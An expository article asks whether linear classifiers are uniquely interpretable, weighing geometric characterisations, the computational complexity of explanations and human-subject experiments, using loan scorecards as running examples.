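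This stability implies convexity. Suppose two approved applicants are a distance 2r apart and the lender refuses the person halfway between them. Each approved applicant is their own nearest approved point, so by stability the refused person's nearest approved point must be within r of both. The only such point is the midpoint, which contradicts the assumption that the lender refuses there.

Requiring stability for both labels singles out linear classifiers even if we ignore exact ties, because people on either side of a tie are almost identical but have very different counterfactuals. It also singles them out when features have limits, which requiring only uniqueness does not do. If incomes and debts run from 0 to 100,000, a boundary that is an arc of a very large circle can give everyone a unique nearest counterfactual, because the circle's centre is outside that range. But this boundary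 is not stable, because people inside the circle have nearest counterfactuals that are slightly further apart than the people themselves.

### The same effect for everyone

Only a linear score can have constant effects, such as the loan rule's 4 points for every extra 10,000 of debt. To prove this, suppose that a score s is continuous and that changing the features by h changes the score by the same amount, g(h), from any starting point.

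1. Making a change h and then a change k has the same effect as making both at once, so g(h + k) = g(h) + g(k). This is Cauchy's functional equation.
2. Repeating h a total of m times gives g(mh) = m·g(h), and dividing h into m equal parts gives g(h/m) = g(h)/m. A change followed by its reverse has no effect, so g(−h) = −g(h). Therefore g(qh) = q·g(h) for every fraction q, positive or negative.
3. Fractions come as close as we like to any number, so continuity extends this to every number t: g(th) = t·g(h).
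4. Let wᵢ be the effect of raising feature i by 1. Changing the features one at a time gives g(h) = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ. Starting from the point where every feature is 0, we get s(x) = w·x + b, with b = s(0).

It is a strong requirement. A first 10,000 of debt may matter less to a lender than a tenth. We could ask only that the effect of changing a feature doesn't depend on the other features, and let it depend on where that feature starts. Every additive model then qualifies, and nothing else does. To see this, start from a reference input and change the features to their new values one at a time. Each step changes the score by an amount that depends only on the feature being changed, so the score is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

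s(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

This weaker condition allows many boundaries that are not flat. A lender who approves applicants within 2 units of (6, 2) can use the additive score 4 − (income − 6)² − (debt − 2)². The two-test tree can also be written as an additive score, with one point for an income above 40,000, another for a debt below 20,000, and approval for anyone with two points.

Additivity excludes XOR, which approves applicants who pass exactly one of the tests, while the box measure did not. Take two incomes and two debts, one of each that passes its test and one that fails, which combine to make four applicants. In an additive model, the scores of the applicant who passes both tests and the applicant who passes neither add up to the same total as the scores of the two who pass exactly one. But XOR approves the two who pass exactly one, so their total would have to be above 0,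 and it refuses the other two, so their total would have to be 0 or below.

A linear model needs only one number per feature, while an additive model needs a curve. This makes the linear model's explanations shorter, but if the true effect of debt is curved, a lender who uses a linear model loses accuracy.

Constant effects are also a property of the score, whereas convexity and counterfactuals are properties of the decisions. A label depends only on whether the score is above 0, so a lender could cube every score without changing any decision. An extra 10,000 of income would then raise the refused applicant's score from −8 to 1 and the average applicant's from 125 to 512, so the effect of income would no longer be constant.

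The decisions do determine the ratio of the weights. Any linear score that makes the same decisions as the loan rule has weights on income and debt in the ratio 3 to −4. We can therefore tell from the lender's decisions that 10,000 of debt cancels out about 13,300 of income, but the 4-point deduction depends on how the lender writes the formula.

### How the properties compare

For two labels, the properties differ in what they let a lender tell an applicant and in how well they cope with other distances and with limits on the features:

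| Property | What the lender can say | Depends on the distance used? | Singles out linear rules when features have limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite coverage | "We refuse everyone in this huge ball." | Yes | Only if balls can extend beyond the limits |
| Both regions convex | "We refuse everyone between these two people." | No | Yes |
| Unique nearest counterfactual | "This is the smallest change that would get you the loan." | Yes | No |
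| Stable nearest counterfactual | "People like you would get similar advice." | Yes | Yes |
| Constant effects | "Another 10,000 of debt costs anyone 4 points." | No | Yes, for the score |

Convexity provides the strongest case for decisions because its proof is the shortest and requires neither a distance nor unlimited features. People could also make the corresponding argument without knowing any mathematics, provided they mean the same thing by "between".

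The many definitions that single out linear classifiers are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence for linear rules than it might seem. They all assume that straight lines and equal steps in the chosen features are meaningful, and they all fail for the loan rule if we replace income by its logarithm. Coverage and unique counterfactuals also rely on the same growing-ball argument. All the properties hold however many features a linear rule has, so none of them shows that a person can follow it.

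### Definitions that depend on the user

Recent attempts to define interpretability in general start from the person instead of the boundary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reaching a conclusion. One applies the model to the features and translates its output into the user's terms. The other translates the features first and lets the user work out the answer. The paper calls a model interpretable for a user if the two always agree. In the loan example, a user told "earns 50,000 and owes 30,000" would have to conclude "refused", which is the rule's output, and match the rule for every other applicant.

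Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Someone good at mental arithmetic may match the loan rule every time, while someone who can only compare numbers with thresholds may match the two-test tree but not the loan rule. Agreement can also be partial, so interpretability comes in degrees. The definition is hard to check directly because 100 yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a smaller set of concepts that carries all the information relevant to the decision and that the user understands.

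Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn this approach into a template for building definitions. They begin with premises about what a particular user needs, and derive mathematical conditions from them. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises:

- The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. The loan rule fails if the user takes "income" to mean salary but the rule also counts benefits.
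- Fixing the concepts must fix the output. The loan rule passes if income and debt are the user's concepts, because nothing else affects the decision.
- The model must combine concepts only in ways that the user can manage. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

Linearity is not among these premises, and the 2026 paper compares changing them to changing Euclid's postulates, which leads to different but consistent geometries. Definitions based on how long explanations take to compute do rank types of model, but these user-based definitions don't rank any one type highest overall. If the premises describe a user who can add up a few weighted terms but can't follow a curve, a short linear rule qualifies and a general additive model may not. If they describe a user who can answer only a few yes-or-no questions, a small tree qualifies and the loan rule doesn't.

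## Are explanations of linear classifiers easier to compute?

Explanations of linear classifiers are usually easier to compute, but other types of model share most of the advantage. For a linear classifier with thousands of features, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, or the fewest features that would have to change to reverse it, in a fraction of a second. No known method does this quickly for every large neural network. The difference between linear classifiers and decision trees is smaller, and which is easier to explain depends on the question being asked.

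### Ranking models by the work an explanation takes

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed a way to compare types of model that requires neither studies with people nor a choice of anchors. They fix a question about a decision, and call one type of model more interpretable than another for that question if answering it is computationally easier. "Easier" refers to a standard classification of problems:

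- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Sorting a list is one of them.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and P would then equal NP.
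- coNP-complete problems are the mirror image, where a quickly checked counterexample proves that the answer is no.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.
- #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are, not whether there is one. Researchers believe that these are harder than all the others.

Barceló and colleagues studied three types of model with yes-or-no features: linear classifiers, neural networks with ReLU units, and free binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. It is "free" if no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case, but the branches of a diagram can rejoin. The paper places four questions as follows:

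| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs are accepted? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

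Explanations are never easier to compute for neural networks than for the other two types, which supports the common view of neural networks. But linear classifiers don't rank above trees overall in the table. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers and NP-complete even for ordinary trees, while counting is easier for diagrams.

### Why sorting is enough

Suppose a lender asks five yes-or-no questions. A steady job earns 5 points, a record without missed payments 3, savings 2, owning a home 2, and a landline 1. The lender approves anyone with at least 7 points. One applicant answers yes to everything and scores 13.

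A set of these answers is a sufficient reason for approval if the applicant would still have at least 7 points with every other answer changed to no. To find the smallest such set, we add features one at a time, starting with the one worth the most points. The job gives 5, which isn't enough, but the job and the payment record together give 8. No single feature is worth 7 points, so the smallest set has two features.

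The same order gives the smallest change that would make the lender refuse. The applicant still has 8 points without the job, but only 5 without the job and the payment record, so two answers must change.

Sorting works because the k largest numbers have the largest total of any k. If the k most valuable features don't guarantee approval, no other k features can. Marques-Silva and colleagues extend this to features with any range of values and weights of either sign. For each feature, they calculate how far the score would fall if that feature took its worst value, and call this δᵢ. They also calculate Φ, the amount by which the score would be below the threshold if every feature took its worst value. A set S of features guarantees the decision exactly when

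sum of δᵢ over the features in S > Φ.

Their example is a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations the person likes. The classifier multiplies probabilities, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it linear. For one listener, the four values of δᵢ are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0, and Φ is 12.26. The two largest values sum to 12.33, which exceeds Φ, so liking the first station and disliking the second are enough to determine the prediction.

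This takes log-linear time, roughly proportional to n·log n for n features. Earlier exact methods for naive Bayes classifiers could take exponential time. Marques-Silva and colleagues can also list every sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, taking log-linear time between one and the next. The applicant with 13 points has four such reasons: the job and the payment record; the job and the savings; the job and the home; and the payment record, the savings and the home together.

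The problem resembles the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem of choosing among items with different values and sizes. This version is easy only because every feature adds the same amount, one place, to the size of the explanation. If the lender instead rated each change by its difficulty, since finding a steady job is harder than opening a savings account, finding the easiest set of changes would be a knapsack problem.

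Sorting doesn't work for trees, because how much it helps to fix one feature depends on which others are already fixed. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, note that even if we knew the smallest reason had k features, we would have no obvious way to find it except to try every set of k features. With 50 features and k = 10, there are about 10 billion sets.

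### Why counting is harder

The five questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the lender approves 16 of them. We can work this out without counting because if someone reverses every answer, the old and new scores add up to 13, so exactly one of them is at least 7. This shortcut fails for most other thresholds. With a threshold of 8, the lender would approve 13 combinations, and the only way to find this out is to count them.

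The 16 refused combinations are those worth at most 6 points. Counting them is the same as counting the ways to pack a knapsack that holds up to 6 kilograms with items that weigh 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 kilograms. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for linear classifiers by turning any such knapsack count into a question about a linear classifier. Sorting no longer helps, because the answer depends on the totals of all the combinations, not just the largest.

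For a decision tree, one can count the approved combinations by adding up the number at each approving leaf. With n features, a path that ends in approval after d tests covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ combinations, and none is counted twice because each combination follows only one path.

A count can be a useful explanation. The lender approves 14 of the 16 combinations that include a steady job, so a person with a steady job has an 87.5% chance of approval if the other answers are equally likely to be yes or no.

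In practice, linear classifiers are at less of a disadvantage here than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can keep a list of how many combinations produce each total and update it one feature at a time. For a scorecard with 20 features and 100 total points, this takes about 2,000 steps, although there are over a million combinations. The problem becomes hard only when the weights have many digits. For neural networks, counting remains #P-complete even with small whole-number weights.

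Even with long weights, a fast method can approximate the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks, because a count accurate to within 1% would be enough to decide whether a network accepts any input at all, which is an NP-complete problem.

Sampling works for every type of model if an error measured in percentage points is acceptable. By the bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the share that a model accepts to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, and few applicants would need a more precise figure.

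### Reasons that hold for most applicants

Allowing exceptions can make a reason much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. For an input with every feature on, a guaranteed reason must include the first feature and 250 others. But if the other 999 features are set at random, about half will be on, so the first feature alone is enough with a probability of at least 0.999999.

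Finding the shortest reason that holds with, say, exactly 95% probability or more is hard for linear classifiers, because it requires very precise counting when a set's probability is close to 95%. The paper avoids this by allowing the standard to move slightly, for example to anywhere between 94% and 96%. Its algorithm has three parts:

1. Sort the features by how much they support the decision, as before.
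2. Pick a standard at random from the allowed range, so that it is unlikely to fall extremely close to the probability of any set that matters.
3. Search for the shortest run of features from the top of the list that meets the standard, using random samples to estimate the probabilities.

This relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time for linear classifiers but remains hard for trees. Exact counting is easy for trees, but it doesn't determine which features to choose. The paper describes linear models as the first class with a positive result of this kind.

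Subercaseaux and colleagues say that the method already takes a lot of computation with 500 features if the standard may move by 10 percentage points either way and the algorithm may fail 1% of the time. The method also assumes that every feature is equally likely to be on or off. If 90% of applicants have a landline but only 30% own a home, the sorting argument no longer holds, and it is an open question whether a fast method exists.

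### The size of the model

The classification measures time relative to the size of the model, so a method classed as fast can still be slow if the model is huge. Some rules that are short when written as linear classifiers become enormous when written as trees. For example, a rule with 21 yes-or-no features that approves anyone with at least 11 yeses can be written as a linear classifier with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 11.

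In a tree for the same rule, the path that approves an applicant with exactly 11 yeses must test all 11 of them. If it skipped one, somebody with only 10 yeses could follow the same path and be approved by mistake. Two applicants with different sets of 11 yeses therefore can't end at the same leaf. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 features from 21, so the tree needs at least that many leaves for approvals. The same argument with exactly 11 noes shows that it needs at least as many more for refusals.

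Decision diagrams avoid this problem because their branches can rejoin. A diagram needs a separate test only for each combination of the number of features tested so far and the number of yeses among them, which comes to at most 231 tests. But no fast method can turn every linear classifier into a diagram unless counting is easy, because such a method would let us count quickly by converting the classifier first.

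Conversely, XOR has a tree with only four leaves, but no linear classifier can reproduce it. Neither type is more compact in general, so a fair comparison has to start from a particular rule.

The classification is also of limited use for models that people might read. With 20 yes-or-no features, a computer can check every possible input, so every question in the table is easy to answer for any small enough model, including a neural network. The differences matter for models with many features, which few people could follow anyway. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. They point out that it is based only on the worst case and that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

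### Where linear classifiers lose their advantage

In the scorecard, the landline never affects a decision. Its single point could change the decision only for somebody with exactly 6 points from the other four features, and no combination of 5, 3, 2 and 2 adds up to 6. Someone who reads the scorecard would probably assume that a landline helps.

Checking this took a few seconds with four numbers, but the general problem is subset sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total and is NP-complete. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use it to show that linear classifiers are harder to explain as a whole than one decision at a time. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the decision for every possible input. For the scorecard, the smallest such set contains everything except the landline. Checking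 whether a set is a global sufficient reason, or finding the smallest one, is coNP-complete for linear classifiers but in P for decision diagrams.

This reverses the result for single decisions, where finding the smallest reason was easy for linear classifiers and hard for trees. A single decision can have many minimal reasons. In the rule with 21 features, an applicant who answers yes to everything has 352,716, one for each set of 11 yeses. But Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has only one minimal global reason, so there is no need to search through alternatives. Checking a global reason is still hard for a linear classifier, whereas for a tree it can be done by comparing pairs of leaves with different labels.

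As with counting, small whole-number weights make this problem easy. The problem also disappears for linear classifiers if the features are continuous. If the lender gave partial points for partial answers, an applicant could have 6.5 points from the other features, and the landline would decide the outcome.

A different definition of a global reason can remove the hardness for nearly every model. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues require a reason to preserve the decision only on average over a fixed dataset. Adding a feature to such a reason never makes it worse, so one can start with all the features and drop them one by one until no more can be removed, which takes polynomial time even for neural networks. The equivalent problem for a single decision remains NP-hard, so the advantage of linear classifiers depends on what one wants to explain.

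Linear classifiers also become harder to explain when counterfactuals have to be realistic. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) add a second model that marks which inputs are realistic, and consider only those. If both models are linear, finding the smallest realistic change is NP-complete, although it is in P without the second model. For example, one model can require a total of at most 6 and the other at least 6, so the search has to find features that add up to exactly 6.

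Trees don't have this problem, because attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first gives a single tree that does both jobs. Two linear rules usually can't be combined into one linear rule. But if a neural network decides what is realistic, explaining a linear classifier's or a tree's decisions becomes as hard as explaining a network's.

The same thing happens if a lender uses two scorecards and approves only people who pass both. An approval is still easy to explain, since failing either scorecard would reverse it. To reverse a refusal, an applicant may have to pass both at once, which again can amount to finding an exact total. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that with only two linear models voting, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is already NP-complete, and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete.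 With five models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

A computer can still go through every combination of leaves in a small group of trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each, for example, have a million combinations. For any fixed number of trees, this method answers in polynomial time every question in the table except the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard to find for even one tree. So a lender who wants to combine a few models and still compute explanations has a reason to prefer trees.

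### Dividing up the score or the decision

Shapley values, which divide an output among the features, are easy to compute for a linear score but hard for the label. One can see the difference in the scorecard. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and compare the applicant who answers yes to everything with this average. The applicant's score is 6.5 points higher, and the chance of approval has risen from 50% to 100%:

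| Feature | Points | Share of the extra score | Share of the extra chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 5 | 2.5 | 25.0% |
| No missed payments | 3 | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| Savings | 2 | 1.0 | 8.3% |
| Owns a home | 2 | 1.0 | 8.3% |
| Landline | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Each feature's share of the score is half its points, so one can read it off the scorecard. Computing its share of the chance of approval requires looking at combinations of features. The payment record, savings and home all get the same share of that chance because they play the same role in the decisions, even though the payment record is worth an extra point. Giving the five features 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points, with a threshold of 3, would lead to the same decisions.

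*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference by showing that, if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This average is easy to compute for a linear score, where it is the score of the average person, and for a tree, where it is a weighted sum over the leaves. For a logistic regression, it is an average of probabilities over all combinations of features, which is #P-hard to compute. It is also hard to compute for a linear classifier's label, where it is the share of approved applicants, because finding that share is the knapsack counting problem again. Shapley values are therefore easier to compute for a tree than for a linear classifier's decision or a logistic regression's probability.

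It also matters whether the features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that Shapley values become hard to compute even for linear regression if the features are related in a simple way, with each depending on one shared category. For example, income and debt might both depend on a person's age group. The method then has to infer someone's likely debt from their income, and the structure of the score doesn't help with that.

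### Curves are as easy as straight lines

Most of the computational advantages of linear classifiers don't require linearity. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied classifiers that add up a separate curve for each feature. If the curves are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), finding the smallest change, finding the smallest sufficient reason and checking a reason all take polynomial time, as they do for linear classifiers. Also as with linear classifiers, Shapley values are easy to compute for the score and hard to compute for the label.

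This is because sorting requires only the best and worst value of each term. For a straight line these are at the ends of the feature's range, and for a spline a computer can find them with a little algebra. The boundary does not have to be flat. Sorting also works for the lender who approves only inside a disc, because the score is additive even though the boundary is round.

The computational advantage depends on each term being simple. It can disappear if each feature's curve comes from its own neural network, because finding the curve's highest or lowest point can then be hard. The advantage remains if each feature has only a few possible values, because a computer can try them all. Ease of computation is therefore a good argument for adding up simple terms, but not for making them linear.

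### What if P equals NP?

The hardness results assume that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved, and some of the finer distinctions need further assumptions. If P equalled NP, the yes-or-no questions in the first table would be easy for all three types of model, and only the counting questions could still be harder for some types than for others.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about whether a logical formula can be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes it as the claim that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, ignoring constants, which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every such c. Cook (2026) reports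 a simpler refutation from November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The classification of explanations still stands. The new running time grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't put 3-SAT in P, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result would not establish that P equals NP. The proofs that a question is NP-complete or #P-complete don't use the hypothesis. Subercaseaux and colleagues' result that relaxed reasons are hard for trees does need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that no algorithm solves such logic problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. The new algorithm is much too slow to contradict that assumption.

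It won't speed up any explanations either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

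## Do people understand linear rules better than other rules?

Experiments with people support linear rules less than their reputation suggests. In one direct comparison, people worked out the decisions of decision trees more accurately than those of linear classifiers. When people learn categories from examples, a linear boundary can make learning easier, make it harder or make no difference. The clearest result in favour of linear models is that seeing the formula helps people predict a model's output when it has two weights, but not when it has eight.

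In some of these experiments, people see a model or an explanation and answer questions about it, much as a refused applicant might. In others, they see only labelled examples and work out the categories themselves. The second kind tests how easily people learn a boundary, which may differ from how easily they could follow an explanation of it.

### Working out a decision by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them three small models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then had to say what the answer would be if one feature changed slightly, with their earlier calculations in view but no blanks for redoing them. The features had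 names like "a" and "b", so knowledge of a subject couldn't help, and someone who guessed would be right half the time. These are the shares of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said that they had really tried:

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
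| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The trees' lead over logistic regression in every row is too large to be chance. Logistic regression did better than the neural network on the changed input, but the difference on the original input could easily be chance. Guessing also makes the gaps look smaller than they are. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer for the original input guessed, about 54% of people worked it out for the tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network.

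The trees may have done better partly because of how the researchers presented the models. Participants saw each tree as a flowchart and had to follow only one path. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet that had them multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results and a constant, and put the total t into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−t)). The answer was yes if the result was at least 0.5. The formula was unnecessary, because its result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least 0. One worksheet also combined weights such as −0.09 and −0.26 with inputs such as −218. People might do much better with a rule like the loan rule, which has small whole-number weights and a simple threshold.

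However, the datasets probably gave the linear model an advantage. Slack and colleagues rotated three of the four so that the categories did not line up with the features, and a tree that tests one feature at a time usually needs many tests to approximate a slanted boundary.

The researchers also counted the operations each model performs. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations, and an answer ten levels down took 32. A linear classifier takes the same number for every input, because it always uses all its weights. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. They consistently failed with the largest neural networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour trying.

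Someone can fill in a worksheet correctly without knowing why the answer is yes, so success on the original input is weak evidence of understanding. The question about a changed input is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, and on that question people scored 15 percentage points higher with the tree than with logistic regression.

### What people gain from seeing the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants used a linear regression to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the first three experiments, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For all but one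 apartment, every group saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The experiments show how much it helps to see the weights, but they don't compare linear models with other types, because every model was linear.

People who saw the two weights were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. In a pilot study, the estimates they made before seeing the model's predictions were also closer to those predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were using them.

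People who saw all eight weights did worse than the other three groups, two of which saw no weights at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments that tested it. Eight features is also a small number for a real model.

Seeing the weights did not make people use the model better. Participants would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model's predictions, but those who saw the simple formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

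Seeing the model's weights sometimes made people worse at noticing its mistakes. The model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added the full $350,000 for each bathroom. Everyone tended to stay too close to the model's price, but people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. This happened in all four experiments except the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the effect disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

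The weights can still be useful for finding mistakes. The researchers chose the apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They were looking for a fault and had time to think, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A lender's auditor may therefore benefit from the weights more than a loan officer.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether explanations help people choose between models. They showed 796 people bar charts of feature importance for two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. Some people saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression, which are both linear. Others saw SHAP values or, as a placebo, random numbers. These are the shares of correct choices:

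| Explanation | Fewer features, all numerical | Extra features, mostly yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 55% | 47% |
| Lasso regression | 54% | 54% |
| SHAP | 53% | 70% |
| Random numbers | 50% | 60% |

Ridge regression did best on one version of the data and worst on the other, where its weights were less helpful than random numbers. The random charts contained no information, so something else must explain the 60%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example they saw. The number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. The researchers therefore caution against generalising from the finding that people predict two-feature models better. But novices may be unable to tell from a bar chart how accurate a model will be, however clear the chart is.

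### The log-odds problem

The weights of a logistic regression are hard to convert into changes in probability. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight w to the score and therefore multiplies the odds by eʷ. How much this changes the probability depends on the starting probability.

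Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob. A model puts Alice's risk of some bad outcome at 0.10 and Bob's at 0.25, and it classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both learn that a certain feature has a weight of 1.61, and they want to know what would happen if it rose by one unit. Since e^1.61 is about 5, their odds would be five times as high:

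| | Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 |

The change would raise Alice's risk by about 26 percentage points, leaving her low-risk, and Bob's by 37.5, making him high-risk. Neither could have guessed these increases from the number 1.61.

The differences can be much greater. If the loan rule is a logistic regression, another 10,000 of income raises the refused applicant's chance of repaying from 12% to 73%. For the average applicant, who already has a 99.3% chance, the same increase adds less than one percentage point.

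Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing logistic regression's S-shaped curve with three straight pieces: one flat at 0, one rising steadily, and one flat at 1. Dividing a weight by about 5.2 then gives the change in probability for a one-unit increase in the feature, as long as the prediction stays on the rising piece. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so from the same starting risks as before, Alice ends at 0.41 and Bob at 0.56.

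To test whether this helps, the researchers surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer, and analysed 36 responses. Participants saw the weights of a small logistic regression and of its straightened version, but were not told what kind of models these were. After three training examples, they considered six cases in which one feature changed. For each model, they said whether the output would rise or fall, and chose the size of the change from four options or answered "don't know".

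Participants judged the size of the change correctly far more often with the straightened version than with logistic regression. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 23 to 50 percentage points. For the direction of the change, the interval is only 3 to 16 points, which makes sense because the sign of a weight shows the direction in both models. With logistic regression, the most common answer about size was "don't know". Even so, most participants said neither model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the straightened version and one preferred logistic regression.

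The two versions are the same classifier if the threshold is 0.5. Both give a probability above 0.5 exactly when the score is above 0, so they have the same boundary, coverage and counterfactuals. A theory based only on label regions can't distinguish between them, even though participants judged the size of a change correctly far more often with one than with the other.

The comparison is a little unfair to logistic regression, since participants who knew the model type could have calculated the answer. But many people who read published weights would not know how to do that calculation either. On public credit data, the straightened version ranked borrowers almost as well as the original, but it turns any risk below about 7% into 0 and any risk above about 93% into 1, so a lender can't use it to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

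### Weights or rules?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules, known as anchors, on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students had to predict what a complex model would do in new cases after seeing explanations of one or two of its earlier predictions. These explanations were either rules or the weights of linear models from LIME, and the students could answer "I don't know". The table gives the results for two of the tasks:

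| | One linear explanation | One rule | Two linear explanations | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: cases answered | 89% | 43% | 79% | 62% |
| Income: answers correct | 68% | 100% | 90% | 87% |
| Income: seconds per case | 28.5 | 13.0 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest: cases answered | 55% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| Re-arrest: answers correct | 98% | 98% | 73% | 96% |
| Re-arrest: seconds per case | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |

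The students were always faster with rules. They were also usually more accurate, although two linear explanations did slightly better than two rules on the income task. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred rules, and many said rules were easier to apply than weights they had to combine.

The rules worked partly because students could tell from them when not to answer. After one explanation in the income task, students with a rule answered about 43 cases in 100 correctly and none incorrectly. Students with a linear explanation got about 61 right and 28 wrong. Someone who must avoid mistakes would prefer the rule, but the linear explanation might be preferable when every case needs a best guess.

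The linear explanations also held only near one case, and students couldn't tell how far to trust them elsewhere. Linear classifiers don't have this problem, but adding up weights takes effort even when the weights are exactly right, so the times are better evidence about linear rules than the accuracy figures are.

A more recent study asked people which form of a rule they would rather use. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar began with formulas that multiply features together, each raised to some power. Taking logarithms turns such a product into a weighted sum. The researchers then simplified two of these formulas, one for loan defaults and one for fraud, and showed 36 people four versions of each:

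- A shortened formula kept only the most important features, which reduced the loan formula from 42 features to seven.
- A directional rule stated in words which features should be high and which low, as in "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" and so on.
- A scorecard gave between 1 and 5 points for each condition that a case met, with a threshold for the total.
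- A tally counted the conditions without weighting them. For loans, it predicted default if at least six of the seven held.

Participants rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the formula. Their choice for practical use varied by profession. The 14 people who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57% of the time and one of the two point systems 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule 18% of the time and a point system 72%. Neither group often chose the formula.

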